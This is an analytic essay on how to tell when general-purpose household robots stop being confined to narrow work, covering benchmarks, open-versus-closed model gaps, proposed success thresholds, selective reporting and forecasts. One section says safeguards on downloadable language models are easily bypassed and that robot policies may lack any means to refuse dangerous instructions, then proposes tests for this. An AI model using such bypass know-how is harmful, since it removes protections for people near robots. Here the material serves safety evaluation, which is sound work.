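GR00T N1.6 tied with π0.5 on PhAIL but completes only a quarter as many tasks on RoboLab. The two tests differ in many ways, but fine-tuning is a likely reason for the different results. If 13 hours of demonstrations can bring a weak generalist model level with a stronger one, a low RoboLab score is poor evidence that a model would be harmless after someone fine-tuned it for one job.

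Simulated results can mislead. NVIDIA warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated scenes may only have memorized them. So it matters that, according to NVIDIA, RoboLab's ranking agrees strongly with one from real robots.

That ranking comes from *RoboArena* (2025), for which evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings. Each evaluator ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then recorded a preference. The project used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven generalist policies. The method is hard to game because no company could train for tasks that the evaluators had not yet chosen.

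FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos 3 Nano and π0.5 finished in the same order on RoboLab and in Positronic's trial on a real arm. The matching order is little help in predicting success rates, since FLUX 3 Action succeeded 43% of the time on RoboLab and 93% on the real arm. It is also weaker evidence about a new kind of system such as AMP1, because it covers only policies that both projects have tested, and AMP1 could be exploiting something that is easier in simulation.

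### The gap in points and in months

The open-closed gap is the difference between the best open model and the best closed one. It can be measured in points, as the difference between their scores on the same test, or in months, as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used METR's time horizons to estimate that open language models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. On a general index, the best open model was three points behind. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.

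For robots, the gap between open and closed models can look very different in points than in months. When Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Action on September 22, its RoboLab table put the best closed entry at 39.0%, four points behind the best open model. By December 5, AMP1 had reached 86.0%. If AMP1 is closed, open models now trail by 40 points. But the best confirmed open model, Praxis-1, is less than two and a half months behind, because no closed entry had reached its present score of 46.2% by September 22.

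A gap in months is measured from past progress, so it doesn't show how long open models will take to catch up. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many tests into one index, on which 400 more points mean ten times the odds of outscoring a rival. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score by 281 points in eight days. An open model level with the previous leader would need about 12 months to gain those 281 points at the pace of the past two years, when the odds doubled every five months. At the pace since September, with the odds doubling every five weeks, it would need about 12 weeks.

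Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving more slowly than general language models, which produced the sudden gains. The two leading models are closed. Open language models usually follow closed ones within several months, so open models might follow as quickly in robot control.

An open model that caught up in coding could still be far behind at controlling a robot arm. A language model's skill with robots normally tracks its skill at coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher with robots than its coding results predict, which means about nine times the odds of success. Playground suggests that the leading companies may now be training their models specifically for robots. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later relative of the open Kimi K3, shows no such extra skill.

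Even if an open language model caught up, it would be hard to use. Playground found that the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. In contrast, FLUX 3 Action needs about 0.05 seconds of computing on a fast data-center chip for each second of movement, so it can easily keep up with the robot arm.

### Companies that do not submit their models

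The gap between the models on a leaderboard may differ from the gap between the best models in the world. The RoboLab list, for example, leaves out Figure's Helix 2.5, Generalist's GEN-1 and Physical Intelligence's π0.7. The only Physical Intelligence models it includes are π0.5 and older ones.

News reports often overlook the difference between beating an older open model and matching a developer's best work. Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reports that Spirit v1.5, which its Chinese developer calls open source, took first place in January on RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tasks on real robots. It succeeded 50.33% of the time and beat π0.5, an older open model from Physical Intelligence. The result did not show whether open models had caught up with that company's best work.

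Companies have little reason to submit their models. A firm that sells a complete robot gains little from first place in a test of moving spoons, and a poor result could drive customers away. Some closed models may also be too closely tied to their makers' own robots to run on a standard arm. The missing models could be much better than the listed ones, or their makers could be avoiding an embarrassing comparison. Figure's and Generalist's own results suggest that the missing models are much better, but the companies designed those tests.

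There are also few places to submit models. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that the field has many benchmarks but few maintained leaderboards, partly because they are expensive to run. Even in simulation, testing one of the largest language models on *LADDER* would cost about $8,000, according to Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform*. NVIDIA has paused submissions to RoboLab while it revises the process.

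The choice of tasks can also decide whether open or closed models come out ahead. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that GPT-6 Astra, which briefly held first place on RoboDojo, did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialized robot models showed the opposite pattern, so a couple more precision tasks could have put another model first. A test with many puzzles will therefore tend to favor closed language models, while one with many tight insertions will favor robot policies, several of which are open.

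The most practical way to measure the gap between closed models and downloadable ones would be for companies to let an independent group run their models through a paid service, without handing over the weights. PhAIL's listing of GPT-6 Astra shows that a closed model can take part in a real-robot test. Physical Intelligence and Generalist could allow the same through the services they opened in October, and the group could then compare closed and downloadable models on the same arm, with the same fine-tuning data and objects.

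### Whether open policies decline dangerous instructions

No published test appears to measure how often open robot policies refuse dangerous instructions. The closest evidence concerns language models. The Decoder reports that users can easily bypass the safeguards of open language models because nobody controls access to the models.

Robot policies may start with even weaker safeguards than language models. A language model can refuse a harmful request in words. A policy that outputs only movements has no obvious way to refuse except to stay still, and it would do that only if its training had included examples of staying still. A company that runs a policy as a service can screen instructions before they reach it, but someone who downloads the weights can run the policy without screening.

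A test of whether robots refuse dangerous instructions would have to distinguish refusal from inability. On RoboLab, π0.5 fails at 72% of ordinary tasks, so it would also fail at most of the dangerous ones, and a careless tester might count those failures as refusals. A better test would pair each dangerous instruction with a harmless one that requires almost the same movements, such as putting a blanket on a heater and on a chair. If the robot attempts both equally often, it has no safeguard, and each improvement in its general ability will also make it better at the dangerous task.

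## Which thresholds, in which combination, would show that confinement has ended

A robot can do well on any one of the six measures and still be narrow, so it takes an argument to get from the readings to a verdict. The argument has three premises:

1. Each measure tracks one source of confinement.
2. A threshold, fixed in advance, marks the value at which that source stops holding the robot back.
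3. When enough sources have stopped holding it back, the robot is no longer narrow.

The first premise is only roughly true. Limited ability, the need for human help, cost and the maker's control are four sources of confinement, and the six measures don't match them one to one. The measures also affect one another. A maker can raise a robot's success rate by adding operators, or cut operators' hours by letting the robot give up on hard chores. Testers therefore have to take all the measurements from the same robot running the same software.

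Some sources of confinement have no measure. Scientific American quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks advising people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size walking robot. When such a robot starts to fall, it has to swing a leg forward very fast to catch itself, and the leg can hurt somebody. A humanoid could be capable, independent and cheap and still have to work away from people. The easiest way to detect this is to test robots in occupied homes and fail any trial in which the residents have to keep clear.

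The second premise is harder to defend because most sources of confinement weaken gradually. A robot that succeeds 91% of the time is little different from one that succeeds 89% of the time. But a threshold can still be useful if someone's decision changes near it, such as when an owner starts leaving the robot unsupervised or a household decides that a weekly chore is worth teaching it.

In the third premise, "enough" has to mean all the thresholds, since any one source of confinement can keep a robot to a few jobs. Even then, the conclusion is less certain than each step. Suppose crossing a threshold makes it 90% likely that the matching source no longer limits the robot. With four independent sources, the chance that none of them still limits it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Raising that figure requires evidence of what owners actually do with their robots.

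### Four robots that would pass the wrong test

Almost every measure, in the form that companies usually report, has a narrow robot that would do well on it.

| Measure as companies usually report it | Narrow robots that do well on it |
|---|---|
| Success in unfamiliar homes | Robot vacuum |
| Hours of running alone | Warehouse arm |
| Little human help | Robot vacuum, warehouse arm |
| Low price | Robot vacuum, performing humanoid |
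| High shipments | Robot vacuum, performing humanoid |
| Variety of jobs | Teleoperated home robot |

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks writes that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. A robot vacuum fails only when someone asks it to do any chore other than cleaning floors, so a test of whether robots are still confined to narrow work needs chores that the maker didn't choose.

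Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of the best warehouse robots above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. One of these robots, Boston Dynamics' Stretch, costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 and seems to unload heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Very high reliability may be a sign of narrow work, because 99.9% is much easier to reach on one task than on a hundred.

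A cheap humanoid that performs on stage does well on measures of price and sales, and its athletic ability can also mislead. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-meter record at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the faster in 9.39 seconds, and then crashed into a padded wall. But robots at such events struggled to hammer nails, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

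The teleoperated home robot is the most misleading of the four. It can do unfamiliar chores, finish long jobs and switch between many kinds of work without new training because its operator already knows how. Only the share of human help shows that the skill is the operator's. If a maker won't disclose that share, good results on the other measures are weak evidence of what the robot's policy can do on its own.

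The table excludes open-weight models because a good downloadable policy shows what owners could install on their robots, but not what those robots do.

### Bars that others have published

Rivière and Denain give the clearest published thresholds, which are more than 90% reliability at a price of around $20,000 for homes and more than 99% reliability for warehouse picking. The home price comes from a comparison with hired help. A professional cleaner in the United States costs an average of $175 per visit, so a household that replaced weekly visits with a robot would recover the $20,000 in about two years.

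These thresholds mark the point where robots would sell, but robots could sell while still being effectively narrow. The home threshold covers laundry folding and cleaning, so a robot could meet it with two well-practiced jobs and find a large market, as robot vacuums did with one.

The table shows what different success rates would mean for a household robot that does 20 chores a day. The last column assumes that each chore takes a person ten minutes, and that after a failure the owner spends five minutes cleaning up and then does the chore by hand.

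| Success rate | Failures a day | Failures a year | Days without a failure | Owner's time saved a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 8.8 | 3,212 | About 1 in 109,000 | 68 minutes |
| 90% | 2 | 730 | 12% | 170 minutes |
| 99% | 0.2 | 73 | 82% | 197 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 7 | 98% | 200 minutes |

At a 56% success rate, Figure's result in unfamiliar homes, the owner would have to deal with a failure almost every time they checked on the robot. At 90%, the robot saves 85% of the time that a perfect one would, and further improvement saves only another half hour a day. This is a good argument for 90% as a bar for usefulness, but it doesn't show that 90% is safe, because two failures a day are tolerable only if they are minor, such as a badly folded towel.

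Each threshold also needs to name a fixed test, because otherwise a company can cross it by choosing a different test. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. Five months later, the company Figure reported failures in 44% of its trials. Robots probably improved in between, but the choice of tasks, robots and scoring could easily account for much of the difference.

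### What happened to Benjie Holson's challenges

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson tried setting tests for robots in advance, publishing 15 challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and demonstrating each himself. The five events covered doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet cleaning, and each had a bronze, silver and gold task. To win, a general-purpose robot working alone had to do the task in one uncut video at normal speed, in no more than ten times Holson's own time.

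Holson chose the tasks to require new technology. Robots trained on recorded demonstrations had little information about force, no sense of touch, crude control of their fingers, and precision that he guessed was one to three centimeters. That was enough to fold towels, but he thought spreading peanut butter or turning a key would need more. He estimated that robots were 3 to 10 years from hanging up a dress shirt. He told Scientific American that he had expected the most difficult tasks to take a year or a year and a half.

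Physical Intelligence did most of the Robot Olympics tasks within about three months. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned its latest model on each task, using under nine hours of data for most. On average, its robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. When the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, it averaged 9% progress and never finished a task.

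The count depends on how strictly one reads the rules. Scientific American credits the company with 11 of the 15 challenges. In its own post, the company counts ten, leaving out an orange the robot peeled because it used a tool, which the company calls a rule violation. The strictest reading leaves nine, because in the key challenge the robot picked up the key from a table. Holson had asked for the keys to be dropped into the robot's hand and sorted there, and he lists that version as still unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his second set of challenges.

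Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now thinks they are at least six years away. He did not cut the estimate further because a robot that works in a video may fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He told Scientific American that each step toward generalization seems to take about ten times as much data.

Fixing the tasks in advance made the experiment informative. The person who chose them had written down why they were hard, so nobody could say afterward that they had been easy. Physical Intelligence made a similar point when it called the tasks a good test because it had not selected them.

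But meeting a threshold of "most of Holson's tasks" would have been weak evidence that robots were no longer confined to narrow work. One successful video was enough for a medal, so a robot that fails half the time could win. The company trained for each task after seeing it, so the results showed how quickly it could teach a robot, but little about what the robot could do without being taught. The tasks also turned out not to need the abilities that Holson expected. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter required sensing force, but the robots managed with cameras near their grippers, which let them see the knife and bread bend. A threshold should therefore measure the result that people care about, over many attempts, without relying on a theory about which ability a task requires.

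Holson's second set of tasks includes separating an egg, hammering in a nail and putting a duvet into its cover. Another requires cleaning up ketchup until no residue remains, because commenters had complained that the robots waved a sponge around without cleaning much. He also stopped requiring videos at normal speed, joking that it was impossible to get companies to post them.

### Six proposed thresholds

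The thresholds in this table are new proposals that no company, regulator or research group has adopted. They apply mainly to homes, where it is hardest to show that a robot can do an open-ended range of jobs.

| Measure | Proposed threshold | Latest value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks | 90% success on chores that outsiders choose, in lived-in homes absent from training | 56%, on three chores that the maker chose | Necessary |
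| Length of task | 80% success on jobs that take a person an hour | About 50% on jobs of 10 to 20 seconds, in simulation | Necessary |
| Human help | Under 1% of working hours | No maker publishes a figure | Necessary |
| Cost of a new task | Under a day's wage, or about $160 | Roughly $3,200 in one case | Early warning |
| Shipments | More than half of units do at least five jobs a month | No maker publishes a figure | Confirmation |
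| Open models | One downloadable model meets both ability thresholds | 46% on RoboLab's simulated tasks | Warning that makers are losing control |

**Unfamiliar tasks.** The 90% threshold follows from the time a household would save. The test would work best if residents chose the chores on the day, since they would ask for what they want done. Two chores in each of 100 homes would make 200 trials, and the robot could fail at most 12 of them to show with 95% confidence that its true success rate is above 90%. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would pass the test about four times in five. The same policy would have to attempt every chore, and it should be the version that customers receive.

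A 90% success threshold is much too high for safety assessments. Suppose an assessor assumes that a robot can't open a bottle of bleach, when it actually succeeds in one attempt out of ten. The chance that it opens at least one bottle in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Assessors should stop relying on a robot's inability to do a task once it succeeds occasionally, even if it is still far too unreliable to be useful.

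**Length of task.** Most single household jobs, such as cooking dinner or cleaning a bathroom, take an hour or less. If the failure rate is constant, a robot that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute chores would finish only 53% of one-hour jobs, so it could pass the first threshold and fail the second. A robot that finishes 80% of one-hour jobs would complete about 96% of ten-minute ones. Owners would find a higher bar for long jobs more convenient, but a robot that successfully cooks four dinners out of five can already do long jobs.

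The dishwasher video and the 200 hours of parcel sorting fall far short of this threshold. Infobae reports that for both tasks, Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, relied on data from the places where the robot would later work. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. If those ten minutes are the robot's running time, and the robot is three to ten times slower than a person, a person would do the same work in one to three minutes.

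Limiting human help to 1% of a robot's working time allows just under five minutes in an eight-hour shift. If the robot is five times slower than a person, that help equals 5% of the labor of doing the job by hand, so the robot still does nearly all the work. The count should include advice, takeovers and physical rescues, but not the time an operator spends on standby for legal reasons. Physical help is easy to leave out. Brooks notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which no record of remote assistance would include.

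**Cost of a new task.** A chore that takes ten minutes a week adds up to roughly eight hours of work a year, which is worth about a day's wage at $20 an hour. If teaching a robot the chore cost less than that $160, a household would recover the expense within 12 months. The four days that Almond spent on one workshop task would cost 20 times that amount.

**Shipments.** The choice of five jobs is somewhat arbitrary, but the number has to be more than three because Figure has already shown that a company can fine-tune three versions of a policy for three chores. At least one of the five should be a job the owner thought of and the maker had not listed.

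**Open models.** If a downloadable model met the first two thresholds, a robot's maker could no longer keep compatible robots confined to narrow work by restricting its own software. The RoboLab score is only a rough guide to how far away that is, because picking up simulated objects is much easier than cleaning a real bathroom.

### How the thresholds combine

A robot would no longer be effectively narrow if the same unit, with the same software, met the thresholds for unfamiliar tasks, task length and human help in one series of tests. All three are necessary. A robot that fails on unfamiliar tasks may be a specialist. If it fails on task length, somebody has to divide every job into small pieces, and if it needs too much human help, it may be relying on its operator's abilities.

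The list omits the cost of adding a new task because a robot that passes the first test can do most chores without being taught, so it already meets the cost threshold for them. Cost is more useful as an earlier measure. If it fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds, owners would start adding jobs well before any robot could do nine in ten of them untaught.

An open model isn't necessary either, because a maker can let its customers choose the jobs. But an open model would make it harder to confine the robot again. If only the maker's own model met the thresholds, a regulator could order the maker to restrict it. Such an order would have much less effect once an open model also met them.

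Shipments would confirm the result, probably a year or more later. If a robot passed the three tests but most owners still used it for one job, something outside the six measures would be limiting its use, such as insurance, noise or a fear of falls. The robot would have shown general ability but would still be confined to narrow work in practice. If owners gave their robots many jobs while test results stayed poor, the fault would more likely lie in the tests than in the robots.

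So far no robot meets any of the three necessary thresholds, as far as anyone has published.

### The case for a long wait

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", although he accepts that it may improve markedly by then. He gives his reasons in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025).

Brooks argues that machine learning systems that recognize speech, label images and write text all learned from enormous amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. For speech, they could draw on decades of work by telephone companies, which had found out what a signal must preserve for a distant listener to understand it. He points out that nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, and video captures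 none of what they sense. He concludes that companies that train robots on video are collecting the wrong data.

He illustrates the point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also cited the newly published tasks of Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, as examples of ordinary dexterity that robots lacked. Within a few months, robots without force sensors did most of them, which is strong evidence against the idea that touch is essential for such tasks. But the woman with numb fingers also lit the match eventually, so touch may mainly make people fast and reliable. The robots that did Holson's tasks were slow and failed about half the time. These results fit a weaker version of Brooks's argument, that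 cameras are enough for a demonstration but not for dependable work.

Brooks also argues, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, that people confuse the pace of research with the much slower pace of deployment, especially for hardware. In 1987 he attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich. Almost 40 years later, he writes, Waymo has a license to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the cars in the city. Holson similarly compares Waymo's first drives on public roads, in 2009, with the first ride he could buy, in 2024.

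Brooks has a commercial interest here, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't build humanoids. In July he complained that companies film their robots in "homes" that are really movie sets, with wide clear walkways and no people. That complaint is partly out of date, because Figure's test two months later used 30 real houses, but the test did not include the clutter and residents he had in mind.

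Publishing how often robots need human help would probably do the most to change a sceptic's mind. Brooks calls the human intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars because it determines whether they are profitable, and the same reasoning applies to home robots. If robots in a few hundred ordinary homes needed help for under 1% of their hours for a year, while doing chores that the residents chose, it would be very hard to keep calling their dexterity pathetic. Good results on tasks that depend on feel, such as buttoning a shirt or finding keys in a pocket, would count against the argument about touch. Brooks also forecast that, as of 2025, the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, and events could refute that forecast sooner.

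### The case for rapid change

Those who expect rapid change think robots' bodies are already good enough. Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence told Sequoia Capital that robotics has always been "bottlenecked on intelligence", because robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago if a person teleoperated them. If he is right, most of the remaining problem is software, which can improve suddenly and spread to existing robots in a day, so the slow history of hardware would be a poor guide to the pace of change.

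Recent results support this view. Figure's success rate in unfamiliar homes rose from 8% to 56% when the company added training on human video. Holson's tasks took three months instead of a year and a half. General language models, which improve much faster than robot policies, have also begun to help. Anthropic found that newer ones are less likely to accept a robot policy's proposed actions indiscriminately, so they can correct more of its mistakes. A home robot is also easier to bring to market than a self-driving car, because it can usually stop when it is unsure.

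The argument is weakest where it infers what a policy could do with a robot from what a teleoperator can do with it. An operator notices when a glass is about to tip and knows which papers on a desk are rubbish. Hausman's example shows that the arms and grippers can make the movements, but not that anyone knows how to train a policy to choose them reliably. Industry predictions also warrant some caution. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips and software to robot makers, said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

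To complete one-hour jobs 80% of the time, robots would need a 50% time horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) of about three hours, if the failure rate is constant. The horizon for robots that combine separate skills is roughly 10 to 20 seconds, so it would have to double nine or ten times. That would take a little over three years at one doubling every four months, METR's figure for software in 2024, or 15 to 17 years at one every 20 months, the pace of Tesla's driving software. Two or three measurements of the same physical time horizon, taken six months apart, would be enough to show which pace is closer, but nobody has published even two.

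A stall would be the best evidence against rapid change. If Figure trained a model on eight times as much human video and the model still failed at a third of the same chores in new homes, the steady fall in prediction error would not be leading to more useful work. Rapid change would also look less likely if success on new objects kept rising while success on new tasks stayed near zero, or if teaching a task still took days of an engineer's time at the end of 2027.

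### Selective reporting and training to the test

Companies can make a threshold look closer than it is by choosing what to publish. Suppose a company tests a robot ten times on each of ten chores, and its true success rate is 80% on all of them. The chance of ten clean runs on any given chore is about 11%, but the chance of ten clean runs on at least one chore is about 68%. The company could then publish a genuine, uncut video of perfect performance. Companies can prevent this by announcing the chores, the number of trials and the scoring before the test, and by publishing every run. Figure did some of this when it fixed its scoring rules beforehand, but it still chose the chores.

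A developer can also train for the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high scores while their models lag in the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. Having outsiders invent the tasks makes this harder. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends crowdsourced comparisons such as RoboArena's for this reason.

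Even crowdsourced evaluations need supervision. *It Can Think* reports that some teams that volunteered to evaluate policies for RoboArena often failed to complete their assigned evaluations. If evaluators can drop comparisons they don't like, the ranking will be biased no matter how original the tasks are.

One useful check is to test robots on both old and new chores. If a robot completes 92% of last year's chores and 65% of equally difficult ones that residents have just thought of, the 27-point gap measures how much its developer trained for the test. Only the score on the new chores should count toward the threshold.

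Holson could do this with his two sets of tasks, but the second set has few results so far. A public comparison may come soon. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* mentions that its author, NIST (the American standards institute) and others plan to show a range of challenges at a humanoid robotics conference in Santa Clara on December 6–9, 2026. These would be most useful if the organizers repeated them with new tasks, because a single event can't show a trend.

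### A jump between two readings

Yearly data could miss the change. If testers take readings only in January and a robot crosses a threshold at a random time, the crossing will go unnoticed for six months on average. Scores can jump much faster than that, as when two new language models raised the top score on Playground's robot index by 281 points in eight days.

A delay is more serious because robots are already in homes and laboratories, and a maker could send thousands of them a much better policy overnight without any change in sales or prices.

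Testers should therefore run the tests whenever a maker releases a new policy, rather than on fixed dates. A full set of 200 trials would be too slow for every update, but 30 trials on fresh chores would reveal a large jump. If a robot that used to finish half its chores finished 27 of 30, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Assessors also need a warning level well below the threshold. Training on human video raised Figure's success rate by 48 percentage points in a single step. If another change of that size is possible, a robot that succeeds at 42% of chores chosen by outsiders could reach 90% with its next update. A warning level of about 40% would give assessors time to review safety cases that depend on the robot being unable to do certain things. Figure's robot is already above that level on chores the company chose, but nobody has tested it on chores its future owners might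 choose.
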